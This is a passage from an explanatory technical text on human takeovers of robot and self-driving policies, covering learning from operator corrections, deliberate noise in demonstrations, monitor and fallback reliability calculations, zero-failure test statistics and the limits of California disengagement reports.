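A robot that drives around a kitchen and uses both arms is harder to take over than one bolted to a table. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built a takeover system for this kind of robot. The operator holds two motorised leader arms that follow the policy's movements. Touching a grip gives the operator control of the arms, torso, wheels and grippers at once, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator fixes a grasp. The parts for the two-armed version cost about $1,257.

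They tested eight tasks, six of them on real robots. For each one they trained a base policy, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections, collected in four rounds of 25. These are the success rates without help, in per cent:

| Task | Base policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 runs with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries, pick and place (simulated) | 53 | 56 | 93 |
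| Fridge and radio (simulated) | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Hang a mug | 24 | 68 | 92 |
| Insert a peg | 28 | 48 | 92 |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | 4 | 76 | 96 |
| Pack books | 12 | 52 | 92 |
| Make popcorn | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Turn on a radio | 24 | 56 | 96 |

Corrections did better than demonstrations on every task, by 36 percentage points on average. Each real-robot result comes from only 25 runs, but the advantage is too consistent across tasks to be luck. The comparison is also fair to demonstrations, since a person controls the robot throughout a demonstration but for only part of a corrected run.

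Between the first and fourth rounds, the number of takeovers per run fell by 63% and the time operators spent in control fell by 72%. The remaining takeovers clustered at particular difficulties, such as getting both grippers around the handles of a basket. Engineers can use these clusters to find the parts of the task that still need more data or a better gripper.

In a separate test on mug hanging, three operators with different amounts of experience each trained their own policy over three rounds. The cumulative share of time under human control fell from 35% to 20% for one operator, from about 16% to 12% for another, and from about 16% to 15% for the third.

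These figures exclude the time operators spent watching, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who takes over for 5 seconds of an 83-second run still watches for the other 78. Fewer takeovers mean less manual work but, if the vigilance research applies here, they also make it harder for operators to stay attentive.

### Which recordings to learn from

A corrected run contains the operator's actions, the policy's actions while nobody objected, and the policy's actions just before the takeover. Engineers must decide how much weight to give each part. Ai and colleagues compared several choices on their two simulated tasks, with four rounds of corrections for each task. Sirius, one of the methods they tested, draws half of each training sample from corrections and most of the rest from demonstrations.

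| Training method | Fridge and radio | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections only | 90% | 93% |
| All recordings, including the policy's own actions | 88% | 11% |
| Sirius weighting | 72% | 79% |
| A second network that adjusts the unchanged base policy | 20% | 47% |

Training on all the data did little harm on one task, but on the other it reduced success from the base policy's 53% to 11%, presumably because the policy was copying its own mistakes.

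The same experiment gives some support for working in rounds. A single batch of 100 corrected runs, all collected with the base policy, led to 80% and 89% success with the best training method, compared with 90% and 93% after four rounds. However, Ai and colleagues evaluated the single-batch fridge policy with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 15 points in its success rate, so a 10-point gain isn't conclusive.

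Discarding the policy's own actions throws away most of the recording. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, try to use the situations without copying what the robot did in them. Their method, SeRA, goes back to old recordings with newer policies:

1. For each recorded observation without a human action, ask the later versions of the policy what they would do now.
2. Accept the newest version's answer only if at least ten later versions are available and their answers agree closely.
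3. Treat the accepted answer as the centre of an acceptable range rather than as the exact target.

The range contains every action $a$ that satisfies

$$\|a - a^{\text{new}}\| \le \|a^{\text{new}} - a^{\text{old}}\|,$$

where $a^{\text{old}}$ is what the robot did and $a^{\text{new}}$ is the new answer. If the robot moved 10 millimetres and the newer policy would move 4, anything from −2 to 10 is acceptable. Training then makes actions within the range more likely. For real human corrections, Li and colleagues use a much narrower range.

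The precautions are necessary because a policy that trains on its own answers can reinforce its errors. On a simulated three-part assembly task, SeRA succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 10% without the agreement check and 36% with exact targets instead of ranges. The later versions can still agree on a wrong answer because they share most of their training data.

On a real robot that picked two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for training on human corrections alone. Part of this gain came from keeping more of the human data. The policy works in chunks of 16 actions, and the standard method discards any chunk that the human controlled for only part of the time. Keeping the human part of those chunks raised the number of successes from 8 to 12. Relabelling raised it from 12 to 16. With 20 trials, that second increase could be chance,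 although relabelling also mostly helped in the simulated tasks.

Li and colleagues also tested the common practice of treating a robot's actions as good if nobody intervened. An operator who doesn't intervene has only decided that the robot isn't in trouble yet. In simulation, copying all of these actions usually produced a worse policy than ignoring them. On the assembly task, with each method collecting its own data, success fell from 94% to 65%.

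### Making mistakes on purpose

Takeovers supply data only after a policy has gone wrong, and rare failures may take many runs to appear. Researchers can instead disturb the expert during the original demonstrations, so that the recordings include small mistakes and the expert's recoveries from them.

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on action chunks came up earlier, analysed the simplest version. The expert chooses a command, the machine carries out that command plus random noise, and the recording stores the command without the noise:

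$$\tilde u_t = \pi^*(\tilde x_t), \qquad \tilde x_{t+1} = f(\tilde x_t,\, \tilde u_t + \sigma z_t)$$

Here $\tilde x_t$ is the disturbed state, $f$ describes how the machine moves, $z_t$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance. Half of the runs use noise. The engineer then trains a policy once, by ordinary behavior cloning, without running an earlier version of it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times $T/\sigma^2$ times its training error. This bound rules out the exponential growth that can occur with plain demonstrations, even on a machine that is unstable by itself. Adding noise to the commands works because a learned policy's mistakes also enter the machine through its commands. If the machine amplifies errors in some direction, it also amplifies the noise in that direction, so the recordings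 contain the most variety where the policy will need it.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The expert must be able to bring the machine back after a disturbance.
- The machine's motion and the policies must be smooth, with no sudden jumps, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are.
- The recording must store the intended command. In a simulated running task, training on the noisy commands was catastrophic, while clean labels allowed disturbances of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.
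- Some runs must be free of noise. Noise shifts the average path slightly, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs can retain an error that more data won't remove.

In simulated running tasks, this one-time collection did about as well as DAgger, and sometimes better. The expert in those tasks was a trained network that responded perfectly to every disturbance, whereas a person reacts late and may overcorrect. Contact also breaks the smoothness condition, because a plug that is a millimetre off stops against the edge of the socket. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks.

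*Robotic Data Inoculation* replaces the random noise with a learned disturbance. A person controls the robot throughout, while a second network adds a small push to each command and holds it for half a second so that the person can react. That network is trained during the session to help the operator finish the task. Li and colleagues give two reasons why it should still produce useful mistakes. An untrained network is bad at helping, so its early pushes put the robot in awkward positions. Later, it tends to make the same kinds of mistakes as a policy trained on the same data with the same goal.

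They compared three kinds of collection on a real arm. The table gives the success rates of behavior cloning:

| Task | No disturbance | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a cable through a port hole | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balance two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Pull a keycap off a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The learned disturbance clearly helped on the first two tasks, but on the keycap task the differences were within the margin of error. Random noise was much less reliable. When Li and colleagues trained on the recorded data with reinforcement learning instead of cloning, random noise appeared to lower success on the keycap task from 81% to 67%.

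In the cube task, operators facing the learned disturbance made most of their corrections while placing and releasing the cubes, which is when almost all failures occur. With random noise, they made many of their corrections afterwards, as the empty gripper moved away. The operators' success rate started lower with the learned disturbance and ended higher than with either alternative. So the policies may have improved partly because the later demonstrations were better, not only because they contained more recoveries.

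Inoculation suits fragile objects because it doesn't require waiting for the policy to break one. But a person has to control the robot for every second of data, so inoculation doesn't reduce the operator's work the way takeovers do.

### Whether the expert has to interact with the learner

Researchers disagree about how much a learner needs an expert to respond to its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues showed that plain demonstrations are enough when the learner can represent the expert's policy and each action is either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues concluded that near-optimal imitation with continuous actions does not require repeated, adaptive queries to the expert either, provided that the demonstrations include the right kind of noise.

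In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues defend interaction for a different reason. They study learners too small to copy the expert. An expert may choose between two equally good actions according to a complicated habit, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right depending on the pattern of the floor. A small network can't learn the habit, but it may be able to learn that both sides are fine, that is, to represent the expert's value function, the total reward to expect from each action if the expert takes over afterwards.

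The OVI algorithm runs the learner and asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. It then searches for the value function that scores the expert's actions furthest above the learner's, shifts the learner toward actions that score highly under that function, and repeats. If one of the candidate functions is the expert's true value function, OVI can match the expert's performance without imitating the expert's habits.

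Viano and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone can't achieve this in general. They construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method without interaction needs more demonstrations as the number of possible states grows.

They tested this in four standard simulated control tasks, with an expert network of 64 units per layer and learners of 2 to 64 units. When the learner was as large as the expert, behavior cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did best at every size. A version that used value functions without interaction generally got worse faster than OVI.

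DAgger declined even though it is interactive. Asking the expert about the learner's own states did not make up for the learner being too small while it was still trying to copy the expert's actions. The evidence therefore supports combining interaction with value learning, but it only weakly supports takeovers as robot engineers now use them. OVI also needs the expert to give actions for states they aren't controlling, which people find hard, and the expert in these experiments was a program.

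For real robots, the most relevant evidence is still Ai and colleagues' comparison, in which corrections beat the same number of extra demonstrations on all eight tasks. But those demonstrations contained no deliberate noise, and none of the experiments in this section compares human takeovers with noisy human demonstrations on the same robot, which would settle the practical question. Until someone makes that comparison, adding noise to demonstrations looks like an easy first step for smooth motions near the usual path. Running the policy reveals errors such as grasping above an object that sits lower than usual, which noise is unlikely to reveal because a person would never make them, even when disturbed.

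A learned simulator can reproduce the situations that a policy's own mistakes lead to, without anyone taking over a real machine. comma.ai, the maker of openpilot, trains driving policies this way. A network trained on recorded drives generates the camera images that would follow from the policy's steering. The recording also contains where the human driver went next, which lets the network work out a path from the displaced position back to the real route. This serves the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted images, but uses a neural network instead of geometry.

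The simulator can produce thousands of near-misses that would be unacceptable on a road. But the simulator itself learned from ordinary driving, so its images are least trustworthy far from where people drive, and a policy can learn to rely on its errors. Finding these errors still requires takeovers on real roads.

### How retraining goes wrong

An operator who takes over late demonstrates how to escape from serious trouble, but the recording contains no human action for the earlier moment when a slight adjustment would have been enough. Even a two-second delay can matter. If a deviation grows 5% per step at ten steps per second, it becomes 2.7 times as large in that time. RaC's first rule should reduce this problem, because an operator who backs out of trouble passes through some of the milder states on the way.

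Poor corrections are harder to detect because training treats whatever the operator did as right. Much of the evidence above comes from near-perfect teachers. In Ai and colleagues' simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but a program made the corrections. Li and colleagues' simulated teacher for SeRA always acted optimally. With human operators, timing alone can matter, since policies did better on average when AutoIntervene rather than the operator timed the takeovers.

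Retraining can also damage skills the policy already had. ALVINN could forget how to take curves after a long straight road, and a policy that trains only on its latest takeovers can lose skills in the same way. DAgger protects against this by pooling the data from every round. Ai and colleagues also restart each round from the same initial network, which takes more computing time but prevents one bad round from carrying over into the next. Adding good data still doesn't guarantee improvement. On the fridge task, the success rate fell from 40% to 30% with 100 extra demonstrations. Every new version needs to be tested on the tasks the previous version could do.

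Giving rare cases more weight can make this worse. If corrections make up 5% of the recorded frames but half of each training sample, each correction frame counts 19 times as much as an ordinary one. A swerve that an operator made for no good reason gets the same extra weight, and the policy may start making rescue movements in situations that don't call for them. In Ai and colleagues' strawberry task, success with the Sirius weighting fell from 79% after the second round to 38% after the third, then returned to 79% after the fourth.

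Failures that nobody notices do damage that is hard to detect, because they enter the data as successes or not at all. If a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and the operator misses 20 of those failures, there are 80 takeovers to learn from. If the operator grows tired or trusting and misses 50, there are only 50 takeovers, and the policy appears to have improved by almost 40% although it fails just as often. If the engineers also add every run without a takeover to the training data, they train the policy on 50 failures as if they were successes.

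A falling takeover rate is therefore poor evidence of progress by itself. Ai and colleagues instead test each final policy separately, without help. During operation, engineers can check the outcome independently of the operator, for instance with a photograph of the packed box, and have a second person review recordings of a random sample of the runs in which nobody intervened. Uber had such recordings before the Tempe crash but rarely reviewed them.

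## Testing whether takeovers and fallbacks work

Someone who has to approve a takeover arrangement usually gets separate figures for the policy, the monitor, the humans and the fallback, often from different teams, and each figure can be misleading even if it is accurate. For each part, this table lists what to measure, a sound way to measure it and a figure that people often report instead.

| Link | What to measure | A sound test | A misleading figure |
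|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Departures per hour on the intended routes or tasks | Unassisted runs, with someone independent checking the outcomes | Error on held-out demonstrations |
| Monitor | Share of departures it detects while there is still time to act | Known departures that played no part in tuning it, including smooth, confident ones | Average detection time over the failures it caught |
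| Human | Share of requests that lead to stable control before the limit | One unexpected request per person, after a long uneventful period | Mean takeover time of practised participants |
| Fallback | Share of unanswered requests that end in a safe place | Nobody responds, in the conditions where people tend to respond late | Share of stops the system completed |
| Retraining | Failures the new version fixes and new ones it introduces | The old and new versions on the same tasks, without help | Fall in the number of takeovers |

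### Combining the links

Count only the departures that would end in failure if nobody stepped in, since a robot that copes with a new tablecloth needs no rescue. Suppose the monitor detects a share $m = 95\%$ of them, humans respond in time to $h = 98\%$ of the resulting requests, and the fallback saves $f = 90\%$ of the rest. The share that nobody and nothing recovers is

$$U = (1-m) + m(1-h)(1-f) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.0519.$$

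Out of 10,000 departures, 519 go unrecovered. The monitor never detected 500 of these, or 96%. In the other 19, the human was late and the fallback failed too. Halving the failures at each link in turn gives very different results:

| Change | Unrecovered departures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 519 |
| Monitor detects 97.5% | 270 |
| Humans respond in time to 99% | 510 |
| Fallback saves 95% | 510 |
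| Humans respond in time to every request | 500 |

A better alert sound or more driver training could therefore prevent at most 19 of the 519. A more sensitive monitor would help much more, even if its extra false alarms made people slower to respond. If it detected 98% of departures, the total would get worse only if the share of timely responses fell below about 67%. That comparison leaves out the harm from the false alarms themselves, which can still make the change a bad one.

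The calculation also shows that another hundred tests of the monitor would reduce the uncertainty in the unrecovered share far more than another hundred tests of drivers. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged departures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%, which puts the unrecovered share between 2.4% and 11%. If drivers responded in time to 98 of 100 requests, the uncertainty in that rate moves the unrecovered share only between 5.1% and 5.7%.

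### When failures share a cause

The formula is correct only if each rate is measured on the departures that reach that link. The fallback handles the cases in which a human responded late, and these may be harder than average. If it saves 90% of cases on a dry test track but only 40% of the real late ones, the number of unrecovered departures rises from 519 to 614. Even if the fallback always failed, the number would rise only to 690, because most of the losses come from the monitor.

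Shared causes matter much more when engineers add a backup for departures the monitor misses, such as an emergency brake that works without waiting for the monitor. If the brake recovered 90% of the undetected departures, only 69 in 10,000 departures would go unrecovered. But if whatever blinded the monitor, such as dirt on a shared camera, also blinded the brake in half of the undetected departures, the total would be 294. Covering the camera while running both systems would reveal this problem, but testing them separately would not.

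The monitor's detection rate also depends on the policy it watches. This means testers can't reliably estimate the crash rate by measuring how often the policy gets into danger, measuring the monitor's miss rate separately and multiplying the two. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut illusory, although it takes much less testing than counting crashes. They saved a neural-network driver at several stages of its training and ran each version through the same simulated trips without a monitor. They then replayed the trips exactly, with a laser-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds before a crash, and scored the monitor by the share of crashes it prevented.

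Terrosi and colleagues found that training the driving network more sometimes made the monitor less effective. It could make the network a safer driver but the car as a whole less safe, because the monitor handled the remaining kinds of errors badly. Their replay leaves out crashes that a monitor causes by braking needlessly.

Retraining on takeovers could easily have this effect, because an undetected departure produces no takeover to learn from. Suppose a policy has 100 departures in 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 95. Engineers retrain on the takeovers and eliminate 60 of the detected departures. The policy now has 40 departures, but the monitor still misses the same 5, so its detection rate falls from 95% to 87.5%. The number of unrecovered departures barely changes, from 5.2 to 5.1 per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the new departure rate by the old miss rate would give an estimate of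 about two.

### How many takeovers a test needs

If each takeover fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ takeovers without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers use the same approximation, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them. That question applies to a test with no recorded failures too.

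| Takeovers without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 0 |

Three hundred takeovers without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is just below 1%. But as the last column shows, a system with half the allowed failure rate still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 takeovers. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer, and 473 takeovers with one failure, or 628 with two, support the same claim. The engineers have to choose the plan beforehand. If they keep making changes that don't improve the system and repeating the 300-takeover test, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

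*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also points out that developers may have adjusted a system specifically to pass the test. The people who choose the test cases should therefore not show them to the people who tune the monitor.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Three hundred takeovers by 30 people, ten each, provide less information than one takeover by each of 300 people, because someone who responds late once is likely to do so again. If the correlation between one person's takeovers is a moderate 0.3, a standard correction makes the 300 equivalent to about 81 independent takeovers, enough to support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3.6%. Software tests can be correlated too, for example when many simulated trips use the same stretch of road. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with this by calculating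 the least confidence an assessor should have after a given number of runs.

### What staged tests and simulation can replace

If a system leaves its training region once every ten hours, observing 300 natural departures takes 3,000 hours. In the example, the fallback acts in only 1.9% of departures, so observing it act 300 times without staging tests would take about 158,000 hours, or 18 years of nonstop driving by one car.

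Crashes are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing reliability in terms of deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their figure of 275 million miles without a death to show that a system matches the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, the largest operator, had driven roughly as far without a driver by mid-2026, but it used many versions of its software, and the calculation assumes one unchanged system.

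Engineers can stage departures from the training region instead of waiting for them to happen. They can cover a camera, fade the lane lines on a test track or move an object just before a robot grasps it, and they can test the fallback by telling the driver not to respond to a takeover request. These tests measure what happens after a departure, but not how often departures occur on real roads or whether the staged ones resemble them.

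Simulation can also make rare situations common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes methods that sample difficult cases more often and then weight the results to correct for it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is how often situation $x_i$ occurs in reality and $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the simulation. Suppose dense fog affects 1 trip in 1,000, and engineers simulate 500 trips in fog and 500 in clear weather. If 25 of the foggy trips fail and none of the clear ones do, each failure gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimate is $25 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or one failure in 20,000 trips. Ordinary sampling would need about 20,000 simulated trips to find one failure.

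The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated fog and the figure of 1 in 1,000. It also leaves out any hazard missing from the simulator, and a simulated driver responds only as its programmers expected. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) sensibly treats failure-free simulated driving as evidence that can strengthen an assessor's confidence before road testing, which then adds its own evidence. The UN rules on driver assistance, in the version on EUR-Lex, likewise contain one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual test tools.

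### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. California required companies to report them every year from 2014, and the reports became the best-known public record of how often test cars needed help. People used the reports to rank companies.

*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) compared 12 companies' reports from 2015 to 2022. Apple accounted for 83% of the roughly 100,000 disengagements in the data. It reported about 304 disengagements per vehicle, while Waymo reported about 0.6. This roughly 500-fold gap is unlikely to reflect safety alone, and part of it may come from how far each vehicle drove.

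Each company also used its own definition of a reportable disengagement, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. This filter is reasonable, but it means Waymo's count can't be compared with that of a company that reports every precautionary disengagement.

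Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports. Many did so because their companies told them to take over if they had any doubt. A company that tells its drivers to be careful therefore gets a worse disengagement record than one that lets them wait, even if both use identical software.

Routes can also change the rate. Suppose a car needs help once per 1,000 miles on city streets and once per 10,000 miles on freeways. If the company reduces the share of its test miles on streets from half to a fifth, its overall rate falls by almost half with no change to the car. A similar shift may affect the California data. Among the reports that Khan and colleagues list by location, the share from streets fell from 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, the reports don't record which types of road the cars drove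 on, so nobody can correct the rates for changes in routes.

The causes that companies state are no more stable. Companies reused standard phrases so often that the 8,216 reports from 2022 contained only 238 distinct descriptions. In 2023 a newcomer, Bosch, supplied 45% of the distinct descriptions and mostly cited problems with controlling the car. Largely as a result, control rose from fourth to first among the causes in all the distinct descriptions.

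The worst flaw in disengagement counts is that, like takeover counts, they look better when a driver overlooks a failure. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* also notes that near misses without a formal disengagement go unreported. It still argues that the long-run decline in disengagements per kilometre is a sign of maturing technology, which is plausible for a company that keeps its routes, instructions and definitions the same. But in 2021 Waymo's software started slightly more disengagements than its drivers did, and in 2022 it started only about one for every 26 started by drivers. This change could come from new software, harder routes or new reporting rules, and the reports don't show which.

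California has now dropped the measure because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV stresses that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports also exclude driving under deployment permits, so they can leave out a company's most mature operations.

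California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules in April. They require reports of system failures, stranded driverless cars, hard braking and miles driven. Reports of stranded cars give direct evidence about fallbacks. Hard braking has a numerical definition that doesn't depend on a driver's caution, but a car that never detects a hazard won't brake for it. System-failure reports cover takeovers after a malfunction that keeps the automation from driving reliably, so they may miss errors that a policy makes when every component is working.

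The rules also require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. Driving that distance without an event supports a rate of no more than about one event per 17,000 miles. The testing provides useful experience but can't establish a low crash rate, and the DMV also requires a structured safety case.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a fair comparison has to use events that reflect the ability in question and account for the amount of driving, the conditions and how each company records events. The operator usually has the best data on all of these but also has an interest in the result, so outsiders need its definitions and methods as well as its totals.

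### Testing people who don't expect a takeover

A sound test of human takeovers uses people who have never taken over from that system, don't know a takeover is coming and have been using the system for a long time without incident. Practice and long uneventful drives both change how people respond. Participants should also resemble the eventual users. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds in California's disengagement data, but the people in that data were test drivers.

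In one practical design, researchers tell participants that they are evaluating ride comfort, let the system drive for at least an hour, and then stage a single critical event on a closed track or in a simulator. Anyone who never responds counts as a failure. The researchers explain the deception afterwards and use each participant only once. If each session takes two hours, testing 300 takeovers takes 300 people and 600 hours, so it is tempting to give 30 people ten takeovers each.

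A test with far fewer than 300 participants can still expose a serious problem. If the true failure rate is 5%, testing 59 people gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In Victor and colleagues' track experiment, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. The 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 19% to 39%, which is high enough to reject that arrangement.

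A manufacturer could also send ordinary customers occasional practice takeover requests at harmless moments. This would produce many realistic measurements, including from people who had been driving for hours. But the drills would keep drivers in practice, so the results would no longer apply if the drills stopped. They also would not test whether drivers notice a failure when the system makes no request.

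Improving the policy makes these tests harder. Someone who uses a system for 300 hours a year gets 30 requests a year if it needs help every ten hours, but only about one every three years if it needs help every 1,000 hours. A two-hour session can't reproduce three years without a request. The remaining departures may also be ones the engineers didn't anticipate, so the scenarios staged for the old version may no longer represent them. Collecting 300 natural departures would now take 300,000 hours, and the engineers would probably replace the policy several times before the test was finished.
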